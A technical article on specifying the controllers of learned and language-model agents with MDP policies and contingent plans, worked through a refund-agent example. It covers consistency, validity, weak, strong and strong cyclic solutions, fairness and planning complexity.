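# Specifying the controllers of learned agents with Markov decision process policies and contingent plans

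## What are policies, contingent plans and controllers?

An agent that acts over many steps has to choose each action based on what has happened so far. A policy specifies those choices by assigning an action to every state the agent may be in. A contingent plan specifies them with branches, giving a separate continuation for each thing the agent may observe while carrying out the plan. Policies come from operations research and control theory, where they are part of a mathematical model called the Markov decision process (MDP). Contingent plans come from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that searches for courses of action leading to a goal. Both are decades older than agents built by training neural networks or by giving a language model access to software tools, and it is an open question how well either can specify what such an agent does. The part of the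 agent to be specified is its controller, which is whatever turns the agent's inputs and memory into its next action.

In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which solves a many-step decision problem by working backwards from the last step, and in 1957 he introduced the MDP. Ronald Howard showed in 1960 that an agent that acts forever and gives later rewards less weight has an optimal policy that does not depend on the time. Karl Johan Åström extended the model in 1965 to decision makers who cannot see the state. David Warren's Warplan-C of 1976, a program of only 66 clauses according to the survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022), could already generate plans with conditional branches. Most planners of the period did not use branches. Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies*, attribute this to three assumptions: that the planner knows the initial conditions, that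 every action has a predictable outcome, and that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. Interest revived in the early 1990s with systems such as CNLP and Pryor and Collins's own Cassandra. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, first published in 1999, then united the two traditions by treating most AI planning models as special cases of the MDP.

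### A refund agent as a Markov decision process

Suppose an agent pays refunds for a shop. Each case starts in state U, with the customer's account details unconfirmed. The agent can check the details with the customer, pay, or escalate.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| U (unconfirmed) | check | C (confirmed) with probability 0.9; still U, with no answer, with probability 0.1 |
| U | pay | R (right account) with probability 0.95; W (wrong account) with probability 0.05 |
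| U | escalate | E (a person takes over) |
| C | pay | R |
| C | escalate | E |

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, T, r)$. $S$ is a set of states and $A$ is a set of actions. $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s, a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The table above is the function $T$ for the refund agent; its top row gives $T(U, \text{check}, C) = 0.9$ and $T(U, \text{check}, U) = 0.1$. Rewards let an analyst rank policies but aren't part of the definition of a policy, so the refund example omits them for now.

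The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. So a fourth check has a 0.9 chance of an answer even after three have gone unanswered, whereas a real customer who has ignored three messages will probably ignore the next one too. Boutilier and colleagues remark that the Markov property belongs to the model, not the system, and that a modeller can usually restore it by including more of the past in the state. For example, one could split U into several states, one for each number of unanswered checks.

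### Policies

In its simplest form, a policy is a function $\pi : S \to A$. For the refund agent, $\pi(U) = \text{check}$ and $\pi(C) = \text{pay}$ define a complete policy, since the case ends at R, W or E. Fixing a policy removes all choice and leaves a random process called the induced Markov chain. Here, the chain moves from U to C with probability 0.9, stays in U with probability 0.1, and always goes from C to R. Let $p$ be the probability that a case in U ends in R. Then $p = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times p$, so $p = 1$. The expected number of checks $n$ satisfies $n = 1 + 0.1n$, so $n = 10/9$, or about 1.11. Under the alternative policy $\pi(U) = \text{pay}$, the agent skips the check and sends one refund in twenty to the wrong account.

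Both policies are memoryless, meaning that the choice of action depends only on the current state. If a case is still in U after forty checks, the checking policy calls for a forty-first. Only one customer in a thousand ($0.1^3$) leaves three checks unanswered, but the policy cannot stop checking while that customer's case remains in U.

LaValle (2020), in *Defining a plan*, calls the same function a feedback plan and lists its other names, including feedback policy, feedback control law, reactive plan and conditional plan. The last name is ambiguous, because planning researchers also use it for a plan that branches. He adds a stage-dependent version, $\pi(x, k)$, which may choose different actions in the same state $x$ at different steps $k$. Boutilier and colleagues give an example where this is useful. Their office robot can deliver mail, which always works, or coffee, which works 30%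 of the time but earns three times the reward. The robot should pick up the mail if it has two actions left, but get the coffee if it has three left in the same state, because it can then try twice to deliver it. With three actions left, the expected values are 2.43 for coffee and 2.0 for mail.

Often the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds to the tuple a set $\Omega$ of observations and a function $O(s', a, o)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The refund case also has a hidden state, which is whether the details on file are right or wrong. The 0.05 in the table is the chance that they are wrong. A finer model would split U into "unconfirmed but right" and "unconfirmed and wrong", and give the agent the same observation in both.

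If the agent simply maps its latest observation to an action, it must do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach" for a robot in an office building full of similar corridors. The general definition of a policy therefore uses the history, the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. In Boutilier and colleagues' version,

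$$a_t = \pi(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A memoryless policy is the special case that uses only the last item in the history. Other policies fall between this and using the full history. They compress the history into probabilities over the hidden states or into a few memory values.

Researchers on language-model agents have adopted this definition almost unchanged. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the policy as $\pi : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of histories and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ the set of probability distributions over actions. A distribution suits a language model because its output is usually sampled at random. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, an action is a tool name with its arguments, and the model receives the history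 as its prompt. One family of tests creates a problem like the refund agent's unanswered check by injecting an error, such as a timeout, after the model's first tool call, which forces a retry.

### Contingent plans

*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) defines a planning problem with sensing as a tuple $\langle P, A, \varphi_I, G \rangle$. $P$ is a set of propositions, each true or false in each state, and $A$ is the set of actions. The formula $\varphi_I$ describes the possible starting states, and $G$ is the set of propositions that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, effects, and a set of propositions whose truth values it reveals.

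A contingent plan for such a problem is a tree whose nodes are labeled with actions and whose edges are labeled with observations. Each node has one child for every observation that may follow its action. To execute the plan, the agent takes the action at the root, follows the edge that matches its observation, and repeats this from the node it reaches. The plan solves the problem if execution from every possible starting state ends with the goal satisfied.

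The same tree can take the form of a small program. *Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states* builds such programs by recursion: the empty plan is a conditional plan, so is a single action, so is a sensing action followed by a choice among mutually exclusive outcomes, and so are two conditional plans in sequence. In that style, a refund plan that escalates after three unanswered checks is:

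```
check; case(
  answer    → pay,
  no answer → check; case(
    answer    → pay,
    no answer → check; case(
      answer    → pay,
      no answer → escalate)))
```

It has seven nodes and four possible runs, with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. The first three end in R, so the right account gets the money in 99.9% of cases and a person takes over in the remaining 0.1%. Pryor and Collins give an example with the same structure, in which someone cranks a lawnmower once or twice and, if it still won't start, jiggles the spark plug.

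Brafman and Shani assume that actions are deterministic, but a check that goes unanswered one time in ten is not deterministic. Cassandra handles this by representing an uncertain effect as a definite effect with an extra precondition that the planner can neither perceive nor influence. It introduces a new precondition of this kind each time the plan uses the action. Three checks therefore introduce three unknown facts, namely whether the customer would answer the first message, the second and the third. These give eight possible starting states, which the refund tree sorts into its four runs in groups of four, two, one and one. Cassandra does not use the probabilities, so it must plan for a branch that occurs once in a thousand cases exactly as it plans for one that occurs nine times in ten.

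A planner doesn't have to write out the whole tree, and for large problems it couldn't, because the tree may grow exponentially with the number of propositions. Brafman and Shani's planner, SDR, works online. It selects one state that might be the true one, assumes that observations will match that state, and solves the resulting ordinary planning problem. The agent executes this solution until an observation contradicts the assumed state. SDR then discards the states that the observation rules out and plans again. This kind of planner still determines a choice, or a distribution over choices, after each history, so a policy describes its behavior even though that policy is never written out as a table.

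*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition for robots that maintain a base on the Moon, with a foundation model (a large, general-purpose trained model) as the planner. It lists four assumptions that fail there: that the initial information is correct, that actions have their intended effects, that sensing takes no time, and that the robot can get back from any state its actions lead to. All four also fail in the refund office. The file may hold a wrong account, a check may go unanswered, waiting for a reply takes time, and money in state W cannot be recovered in the model.

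### Two forms of one behaviour

Converting between trees and maps is straightforward. To get a policy from a tree, we follow each history $h$ along the tree's edges and let $\pi(h)$ be the action at the node where the history ends. To get a tree from a policy on histories, we fix a starting situation and a number of steps. We label the root with the policy's first action, draw an edge for each possible observation, label each child with the action for the lengthened history, and repeat until the steps run out. A tree and a policy describe the same behaviour if they yield the same action after every history that can occur from the start. In *On Planning while Learning*, Safra and Tennenholtz build this equivalence into their definition of a plan. They define a plan as a function from the agent's history of states and actions to an action, and a plan that is sure to reach the goal can also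 take the form of a decision tree.

The refund policy and the refund plan above are nearly the same, but after a third silence the plan escalates and the policy checks again. No memoryless policy over U and C can reproduce the plan, because the plan requires two different actions in state U. Adding a counter to the state fixes this. U is split into $U_0$, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ according to the number of unanswered checks, and the policy checks in the first three, escalates in $U_3$, and pays in C. LaValle's stage-dependent form also works, with $\pi(U, k) = \text{check}$ for $k \le 3$ and $\pi(U, 4) = \text{escalate}$.

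Conversely, no finite tree captures the original policy, because a tree that checks $n$ times ends with a fraction $0.1^n$ of customers yet to answer. Pointing the "no answer" edge back to the check it came from solves this by turning the tree into a graph with a loop. Kaelbling and colleagues note that tasks without a fixed end generally need such loops. They add that for some POMDPs even a finite graph with loops is not enough, because the best behaviour requires counting without limit, and they conclude that "in the limit, a plan is actually a program".

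The two forms also differ in which cases they cover. A policy covers every state, including those the agent can never reach from where it starts, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, while a tree covers only cases that start from one initial situation. Suppose a colleague confirmed the customer's details yesterday, so the case arrives in state C. The policy has an entry for C, and the agent pays. The tree starts with a check and does not cover a case that begins halfway down.

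A bare map from states to actions, such as "U: check, C: pay", doesn't show that cases open in U, which outcomes count as success, or how a typical case unfolds. Working those out also requires the model $T$ and a goal. A contingent plan written as a tree does show the possible runs in order. Neither form helps with an observation that nobody foresaw. If the customer replies that the account is closed, the refund policy has no state for that reply, and a program made of case branches fails when none of its conditions holds.

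Either a policy or a contingent plan can be the smaller specification, depending on the problem. *Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, describes a robot on a grid of 100 cells with four moves. There are about $10^{60}$ possible policies, but each is a list of only 100 entries, and the same list works however long the robot keeps moving. Pollock's *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning* gives a case where the plan is smaller. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which earns 100 dollars if it succeeds. On average, half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to press, and between presses it may pay a dollar to look at the table. People see at once that the best plan is to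 press every button once and never look. But a policy with an entry for each of the world's $2^{600}$ states, about $10^{180}$, would be too large for any computer to store. Pollock concedes that a cleverer way of grouping states might make the policy manageable, and does not claim that the difficulty is one of principle.

### The controller

Tables and trees do nothing until some mechanism puts them to work. In a running agent, that mechanism takes in an observation, combines it with whatever memory the agent keeps, and produces an action. Write $m_t$ for the memory at step $t$. A controller is then a pair of functions,

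$$a_t = g(m_t, o_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = u(m_t, a_t, o_t),$$

where $g$ may involve chance. To carry out the three-check plan the refund agent needs a memory that counts to three; for the memoryless policy it needs none. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which deals with agents that recover from failures, has a formula of this kind for language-model agents. It sets $m_t = f(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history before the current observation and $f$ may cut the history short, summarise it, or retrieve pieces of it.

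Researchers draw the boundary of the controller in different places. Li and colleagues identify the policy with the internal parameters of the language model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) divides the policy between the language model and the scaffold, $\pi_{\text{overall}} = f(\pi_{\text{LLM}}, \pi_{\text{scaffold}})$. The scaffold is the software around the model that manages prompts and memory and routes tool calls, while the tools count as part of the environment.

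The wider boundary is better for specification. If the refund agent's prompt builder is replaced with one that drops old messages, the agent may lose count of its checks even though the model's parameters haven't changed. So the controller of a language-model agent has to include the prompt builder, the model, and the code that turns the model's output into an action. Deciding what else to include still takes some judgement. If a messaging library automatically resends every unanswered check twice before it reports a failure, three unanswered checks become nine messages, and whether the agent has kept to its plan depends on whether the library counts as part of the controller.

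### Three senses of "specify"

A policy or plan can specify a controller by describing what it does, by prescribing what it must do, or by being what the agent executes. People switch between these senses without noticing. Kaelbling and colleagues introduce a policy as "a description of the behavior of an agent", say in the same paragraph that it specifies an action "to be taken" in each state, and later have the agent act by executing it. This does no harm in their setting, because the agent executes the same policy that was computed. Boutilier and colleagues mention the engineering practice behind this, in which someone works out the policy in advance and programs it into a device that executes it without further deliberation.

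A policy table for a learned agent can describe what the agent does, prescribe what it should do, or serve as its controller, and a mismatch between the table and the agent's behavior means something different in each case. Suppose the refund table has the entry "U: check", but the log shows that the agent paid in state U. If the table was meant as a description, it is wrong, and whoever compiled it should correct it. If it was meant as a prescription, the agent is at fault and the table needs no change. If the software looks up its actions in the table, the entry can't explain the payment, so the engineers should look for a bug in the lookup or an input that wrongly identified U as C.

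The table alone doesn't settle which of these it is. Turner's *Computational Intention* illustrates this with the formal definition of a greatest common divisor. By itself, the definition describes a relation between three numbers. It becomes a specification only when someone takes it to govern a program, so that a mismatch counts as an error in the program.

A prescription can also specify much less than a full policy does. Huang and colleagues treat the foundation model in their lunar robot as an untrusted black box and do not describe it. Instead, they restrict what the robot executes. It may take reversible actions on the model's assumptions, but it must not take an irreversible action until sensing has verified all the action's preconditions. In 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, the robot took no hazardous action under this rule. Under an older rule that lets the robot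 act on unverified assumptions, it took one in 7% of those trials. For the refund agent, the corresponding rule is never to pay from U. The policy and the three-check plan both satisfy this rule, and so would a language model whose behaviour nobody has described, as long as separate software holds the payment until the customer has answered.

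## When is a policy or contingent plan consistent and valid?

A controller is consistent if it gives the same well-defined choice whenever it has the same information. A policy or plan is valid if the agent can carry out every action it prescribes and reaches the goal in the sense required. An analyst can split both definitions into smaller conditions, write each as a formula, and test each separately against a model. The refund agent is a small example that can show how each condition fails.

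### One choice wherever the information is the same

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, represents a plan as a graph in which some nodes carry actions and others carry branches. Each branch has a formula $\varphi_i$ as its label, and the agent follows the branch whose formula is true. This only works if exactly one label is true when the agent gets there. If $S_n$ is the set of states in which the agent can arrive at branch node $n$, the condition is

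$$\text{for every } s \in S_n \text{ there is exactly one } i \text{ such that } \varphi_i \text{ is true in } s.$$

Suppose someone adds a rule for large refunds, so that the branches after a check are labeled "answer" (pay), "no answer" (check again) and "over 500 dollars" (escalate). When a customer who is owed 600 dollars answers, two labels are true and the plan calls for both paying and escalating. If the "no answer" branch is then removed, a customer who is owed 20 dollars and doesn't answer matches no label.

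The condition is slightly different for controllers that choose at random. The same information must always yield the same action probabilities. A refund agent satisfies this condition if, after identical histories, it always has a 90% chance of paying and a 10% chance of escalating.

The labels must also concern things the agent can see, so Rintanen allows only observable variables in them. Bonet and Geffner, in *Policies that Generalize*, impose the same restriction on memoryless policies. If $o(s)$ is the observation that the agent receives in state $s$, then

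$$o(s) = o(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s) = \pi(s').$$

The finer refund model has separate states for right and wrong details, which makes it easy to write a policy that breaks this rule. The policy "pay if the details are right, check if they are wrong" never pays the wrong account or bothers a customer needlessly. It is a proper function from states to actions, but no agent can follow it because the two states look the same to the agent.

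If the controller has memory, the condition applies to pairs of a memory value and an observation. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) gives an example much like the three-check refund plan. An agent tries a door twice and then goes to another. Its two different responses to a closed door are consistent because its memory has changed.

A running controller can't violate this condition, because $g(m_t, o_t)$ depends only on $m_t$ and $o_t$. So if two cases look identical in the logs but a refund agent treats them differently, and its choices aren't random, the analyst has left something out of $m$ or $o$, perhaps a timestamp that the prompt builder inserts.

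A policy that depends only on what the agent can observe can be very short. Bonet and Geffner describe a robot that has to clean a row of cells, starting from the left end. It senses only whether its current cell is dirty and whether that cell is the last. The policy is to suck up dirt if there is any, and otherwise to move right unless the cell is the last. A row of ten cells has $10 \times 2^{10} = 10{,}240$ states but only four possible observations, and the same policy works for a row of any length.

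### Actions that the agent can carry out

Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions that are possible in state $s$. A policy satisfies applicability if

$$\pi(s) \in A(s) \quad \text{wherever } \pi(s) \text{ is defined.}$$

The refund table has no row for checking in state C, so a policy with $\pi(C) = \text{check}$ fails. Plans without branches often fail in this way when something goes wrong partway through. In a delivery example from *Planning and Optimization* (Röger and Keller, 2018), the plan is to move left, pick up a package, move right and drop it. With probability 0.2, an outcome occurs that the plan does not account for, and the final drop is then impossible. If a policy is randomized, every action with non-zero probability must be possible.

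When several states look the same to the agent, the action its policy prescribes has to be possible in all of them. Suppose nobody can pay into a frozen account and a refund agent can't see which accounts are frozen. Then a valid policy can't prescribe payment for an observation that frozen and unfrozen accounts share, even if only one account in a thousand is frozen. Modellers can avoid this by treating the action as always possible but sometimes ineffective. Bonet and Geffner do this for a counter, which the action "decrease" leaves unchanged at zero. This is usually the more accurate model for agents that call software tools, since an agent can always send a request and get an error message.

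The policy must also not run out of instructions. Let $S_\pi(s_0)$ be the smallest set that contains the starting state $s_0$ and every state to which the policy's actions can lead from a non-goal state already in the set. With $G$ as the set of goal states, the policy is closed if

$$\pi(s) \text{ is defined for every } s \in S_\pi(s_0) \setminus G.$$

Nau's harbor example fails this condition. The policy is to unload an item from a ship, park it, and deliver it from the first parking area. But parking can also put the item in a second area, or leave it in transit if there is no space, and the policy has no action for either state. Adding the missing entries repairs the policy. A refund agent's policy that pays from U cannot be repaired this way, because the money may end up in the wrong account (state W), where no action is possible.

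Closure covers only the outcomes in the model. The refund policy that checks and then pays is closed with respect to the table, even though it has no entry for a customer whose account no longer exists.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

A policy can meet all these conditions and still not reach the goal. A policy that repeats "Check" in U without limit would be closed even if no customer ever answered. When actions have uncertain outcomes, "reaching the goal" can also mean several things. Traverso (1999) formalized three of these meanings in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, using temporal logic, a notation for properties of runs. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) developed algorithms for all three in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* and built them into the MBP planner.

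*Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning* (Baral, Eiter and Zhao) states the definitions in terms of a graph. Its nodes are the states the agent can reach by following the policy, and its edges are the possible moves between them. A terminal state is one with no outgoing edge.

- A policy is a **weak** solution if, from every starting state, at least one path leads to a terminal state in $G$.
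- It is a **strong** solution if the graph has no cycles and every terminal state is in $G$. A run then takes fewer actions than there are states in the graph.
- It is a **strong cyclic** solution if some terminal state is reachable from every state in the graph, and every terminal state is in $G$.

The corresponding temporal logic formulas are $EF\,g$, $AF\,g$ and $AG\,EF\,g$, where $g$ means "the goal holds". $A$ means "on every run that follows the policy", $E$ means "on some such run", $F$ means "eventually" and $G$ means "always". The formula $AG\,EF\,g$ requires that, from every point on every run, some continuation reaches the goal.

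For the refund agent, the grade depends on whether the goal is R alone (the right account gets the money) or also includes E (a person takes over).

| Controller | Goal is R | Goal is R or E |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | weak (probability 0.95) | weak (0.95) |
| Check until answered, then pay | strong cyclic (1) | strong cyclic (1) |
| Check up to three times, then pay or escalate | weak (0.999) | strong, at most four actions |
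| Escalate at once | not a solution (0) | strong, one action |

"Check until answered, then pay" is not strong because its graph has a loop from U back to U. The plan capped at three checks always ends, but sometimes in escalation, so it is strong only if escalation is an acceptable end. If it isn't, the capped plan is only weak. Paying at once is also weak, even though it fails fifty times as often, because the three grades don't depend on how likely a failure is.

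No controller, whatever its memory, is a strong solution for R alone, because a check may go unanswered, a payment from U may reach the wrong account, and escalation leads to E. So the shop has to accept either a loop or an imperfect ending. If it accepts E, a controller whose only action is to escalate every case also counts as a strong solution, though it does no work. To exclude that controller, the shop has to add a requirement, for example that the agent may escalate only after three unanswered checks.

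Terms for these grades vary. Bonet and Geffner call a policy valid if it is strong cyclic. Nau calls strong solutions "acyclic safe", strong cyclic solutions with loops "cyclic safe", and policies that may get stuck away from the goal "unsafe". These terms ignore harm done along the way, so a refund agent that emailed a customer's bank details to strangers before paying the right account would still count as safe.

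### Strong cyclic solutions and probability 1

Strong cyclic solutions allow runs of any length. *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) gives the example of hitting a coconut until it breaks, with no upper limit on the number of hits. But in an MDP with finitely many states, a memoryless policy is strong cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal with probability 1.

To see why, suppose that the policy can reach $n$ non-goal states and that the smallest non-zero probability among its moves is $p$. If the policy is strong cyclic, each of those states has a path to the goal of at most $n$ steps. The agent follows that path with probability at least $p^n$. So the probability that it has not reached the goal after $k$ stretches of $n$ steps is at most

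$$(1 - p^n)^k,$$

which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Conversely, if the policy is not strong cyclic, then it can reach some state from which it never gets to the goal. It reaches that state with a probability above zero, so its overall probability of success is below 1.

For the refund policy, $n = 2$ and $p = 0.1$, which gives a bound of $0.99^k$. The true probability of failure falls much faster. Even if customers answered only one check in a thousand, the policy would still succeed with probability 1, though the expected number of checks would rise from 1.11 to 1,000. The same reasoning applies to finite-state controllers if we replace states with pairs of a state and a memory value.

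When the model lists possible outcomes without probabilities, a fairness assumption takes their place. In Bonet and Geffner's definition, a run is fair if it ends, or if whenever one outcome of an action in a state occurs infinitely often, every other outcome of that action in that state does too. An endless run of unanswered checks is unfair, because the outcome "answer" never occurs. A policy is strong cyclic exactly when all its fair runs reach the goal.

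The words "in that state" matter because a simpler version of fairness does not rule out coordination between the outcomes of different actions, as D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018) show in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*. For example, a joint account might have two owners who must both confirm on the same day. Every day the agent asks Ann and then Bob. Ann answers only on odd days and Bob only on even days. Each request succeeds infinitely often and fails infinitely often, yet the agent never gets both confirmations on one day. Fairness for each state excludes this run because on odd days the agent asks Bob in the state "Ann has confirmed", and in that state Bob never answers.

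Whether a real system is fair is a question of fact. In an example from Bonet and Geffner, an agent must reduce a counter to zero. Their simplified model has one state for "positive" and one for "zero", and decreasing a positive counter may lead to either. In this model, "decrease while positive" is strong cyclic. Suppose a bug makes the real counter jump from 1 back to 3, so that it cycles through 3, 2, 1 and never reaches zero. Every move still agrees with the simplified model. The model's uncertainty came from omitted detail, not from chance, so there was no reason to expect each outcome to occur eventually.

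Even real chance is not enough if the odds keep getting worse. Suppose a customer answers the first check with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with 1/16, and so on. An answer is always possible. But the probability that the customer never answers is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The proof above doesn't apply here because the model needs a separate state for each number of unanswered checks, so there are infinitely many states and no smallest probability $p$.

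### Knowing which branch to take

By the mid-1990s several programs could generate conditional plans, but there was no clear general account of what made such a plan correct. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, proposed that the agent must know at the outset that the plan will lead to a final situation where the goal holds. This excludes plans that merely happen to work. For example, a refund agent that pays immediately succeeds in 95% of cases, but it never knows beforehand that it will succeed.

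Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, restates Levesque's condition for finite-state controllers. In simplified notation, it is:

$$\text{for every } s \in I \text{ there is an } s' \in G \text{ such that } (q_0, s) \to^{*} (q_F, s').$$

$I$ is the set of situations that the agent considers possible at the start, and $G$ is the set of situations in which the goal holds. The arrow means that the controller, starting in $s$ with memory value $q_0$, can reach its final memory value $q_F$ in situation $s'$. So the controller must finish with the goal achieved, whichever situation in $I$ it starts from.

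Belle's example is an agent that has to cut down a tree whose thickness is between 1 and 10 units. Each chop removes one unit, and chopping is impossible once the tree is down. No fixed number of chops works for every tree. Seven chops would leave a ten-unit tree standing, and on a three-unit tree the agent couldn't make the fourth chop. A controller can instead look after each chop and stop once the tree is down. On a tree of thickness $d$, it finishes after exactly $d$ chops and $d$ looks, so it satisfies the formula in all ten starting situations.

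An agent that reaches a branch point in a plan must know which branch to take. Suppose the plan is "if the details on file are right, pay; otherwise escalate". In every possible starting state, one of the two branches ends acceptably, but an agent that hasn't checked the details can't tell which. The plan is missing a sensing action, a fault that Levesque analyzes with variants of a small example plan. Belle's controllers can branch only on what the agent has sensed, because the next memory value depends only on the current memory value and the latest observation. Without its look action, the tree controller could not decide when to stop.

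An agent may need a separate plan to get the necessary knowledge, and the two plans can conflict. Pollock gives the example of someone whose lunch plans depend on tomorrow's weather forecast. Buying a television to see the forecast might leave too little money for lunch, so buying a newspaper could be better. Pollock also notes that attempts to get information can fail or mislead. A call to directory assistance gives no answer if the number is unlisted and a wrong answer if the number has changed.

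Levesque assumed exact sensors and actions with predictable effects. Belle relaxes the second assumption by letting each chop fail with probability 0.1. The formula then requires only one successful run from each starting situation, so it tests for weak solutions. Belle adds the termination condition that the controller can still finish from every point it may reach. The tree controller meets both conditions and stops only after seeing that the tree is down, so it is strong cyclic.

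Success may be impossible from some starting situations. In another of Belle's examples, the agent gives weight 0.4 each to wooden trees of thickness 1 and thickness 2, and weight 0.2 to a metal tree that chopping doesn't affect. The controller fails the original condition because of the metal tree, but it passes two weaker conditions that Belle offers. One requires success only from starting situations that each have more than a certain weight, such as 0.3. The other requires the situations from which success is possible to have a certain total weight, such as 0.7; here they have 0.8. Belle doesn't think any one definition of correctness suits every purpose. A customer with a dead mailbox is like the metal tree, since no number of checks will produce an answer. If such customers exist, "check until answered" is not strong cyclic, and the capped plan is the safer choice.

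### An older sense of "consistent"

Partial-order planning uses "consistent" in a different sense. A partial-order plan is consistent if its ordering has no cycles and no step threatens a causal link. A partial-order planner leaves steps unordered unless it has a reason to order them, and it records why each step is in the plan. Pollock writes these records, called causal links, as ⟨step 1, subgoal, step 2⟩. For example, ⟨check, account confirmed, pay⟩ means that the check is there to make "account confirmed" true in time for the payment. A step threatens a link if it could come between the two linked steps and undo the subgoal.

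Suppose the refund agent must also import an updated customer file, and the import erases any confirmation. If the import could come between the check and the payment, it threatens the link. The planner can remove the threat by placing the import before the check or after the payment. But if other constraints already require the import to come after the check and before the payment, either choice creates a cycle in the ordering, and the planner must find a different plan.

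This sense of consistency concerns how the steps of a plan affect one another, not what the agent can observe. A consistent plan may still be invalid because it has open conditions, which are preconditions that no step yet achieves. Pollock argues that neither threats nor open conditions necessarily rule out a plan once the planner takes probabilities into account. A threat may reduce the chance of success only slightly, and an open condition may come true without the agent's help, as when a friend has promised to be at a certain place. A set of requirements is consistent in a different sense, which is that at least one controller can satisfy them all.

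### Finding a valid plan and checking one

If the model lists every state and move, finding a valid policy is fairly easy. Baral and colleagues give an algorithm for strong cyclic solutions that runs in time at most proportional to the number of states times the number of moves. The earlier method of Cimatti and colleagues, as Baral and colleagues describe it, works backwards from the goal to find weak solutions and repeatedly prunes the problem until a strong cyclic solution is left. For the refund agent with goal R, working backwards finds paying in C, and both checking and paying in U. Paying in U can lead to W, from which R is unreachable, so the method removes it, leaving the policy "check until answered, then pay".

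Most planning problems come in a more compact form, as a list of true-or-false variables and rules for how actions change them. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ states, so an algorithm that goes through every state needs exponential time. Rintanen gives the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists that is certain to reach the goal:

| Problem | Complexity | Resources that suffice |
|---|---|---|
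| One starting state, predictable actions | PSPACE-complete | memory polynomial in the size of the problem |
| Uncertain outcomes, agent sees the full state | EXP-complete | exponential time |
| Uncertain start or outcomes, agent sees nothing | EXPSPACE-complete | exponential memory |
| Uncertain start or outcomes, agent sees part of the state | 2-EXP-complete | doubly exponential time |

"Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as any problem solvable with those resources. Rintanen proved the result for agents that see only part of the state. The planner then has to track the set of states the agent might be in. Ten binary variables give 1,024 states, but $2^{1024}$ sets of states, or about $10^{308}$.

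Rintanen's proof for agents that can't observe anything shows how ignorance makes planning harder. The planning problem simulates a computer with an exponentially long memory tape but tracks only one cell, which the starting conditions leave unspecified. Since the plan can't depend on which cell is tracked, it is guaranteed to work only if it is correct for every cell.

If the agent can't see the full state and only has to succeed with probability at least $c$, where $0 < c < 1$, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Longer plans may keep raising the probability of success, and there is no general limit on how long a plan may need to be. The planner also has to track probability distributions over states, and there are infinitely many of these, while for success with probability 1 it only needs to track which states are possible. When the agent sees the full state,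 deciding whether it can succeed with probability at least $c$ is again EXP-complete.

Checking a given policy is much easier than finding one. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every move that the policy allows, confirming that every non-goal state it reaches has an action and that the action is possible there. It then works backwards from the goal along the same moves. If the backward pass reaches every state found in the forward pass, the policy is strong cyclic, and if there are also no loops, the policy is strong. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of moves. Poole and Mackworth's grid robot has $10^{60}$ possible policies, but checking one of them only requires going over 100 cells forwards and backwards.

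For a plan with memory, the checker does the same with pairs of a state and a node of the plan. If the model is in compact form, there may be exponentially many pairs, but the checker doesn't have to store them all at once and needs only memory polynomial in the size of the problem and the plan. Unless the plan is enormous, checking it is much easier than finding one, which can take doubly exponential time. With learned agents, training has already produced the controller, so it only has to be checked. But the checker has to look up what the controller does in each case, which is simple for a table or a graph and much harder for a neural network.

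## What can a specification leave open without contradicting itself?

Weak, strong and strong cyclic are grades for one finished policy. A shop that writes rules for its refund agent seldom wants to fix every choice, and its rules exclude some controllers while leaving others in play. One can therefore treat a specification as the set of controllers it accepts. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of controllers that the agent could run, $\Phi \subseteq \mathcal{K}$ the specification, and $\Psi \subseteq \mathcal{K}$ the set of controllers that meet some further requirement. Then

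$$\Phi \text{ is consistent if } \Phi \neq \varnothing, \qquad \Phi \text{ entails } \Psi \text{ if } \Phi \subseteq \Psi.$$

The rule "never pay from U" is consistent, because an agent that escalates every case obeys it. The rule guarantees that no money goes to the wrong account, since only a payment from U can lead to W in the refund table, but it doesn't guarantee that any customer gets a refund.

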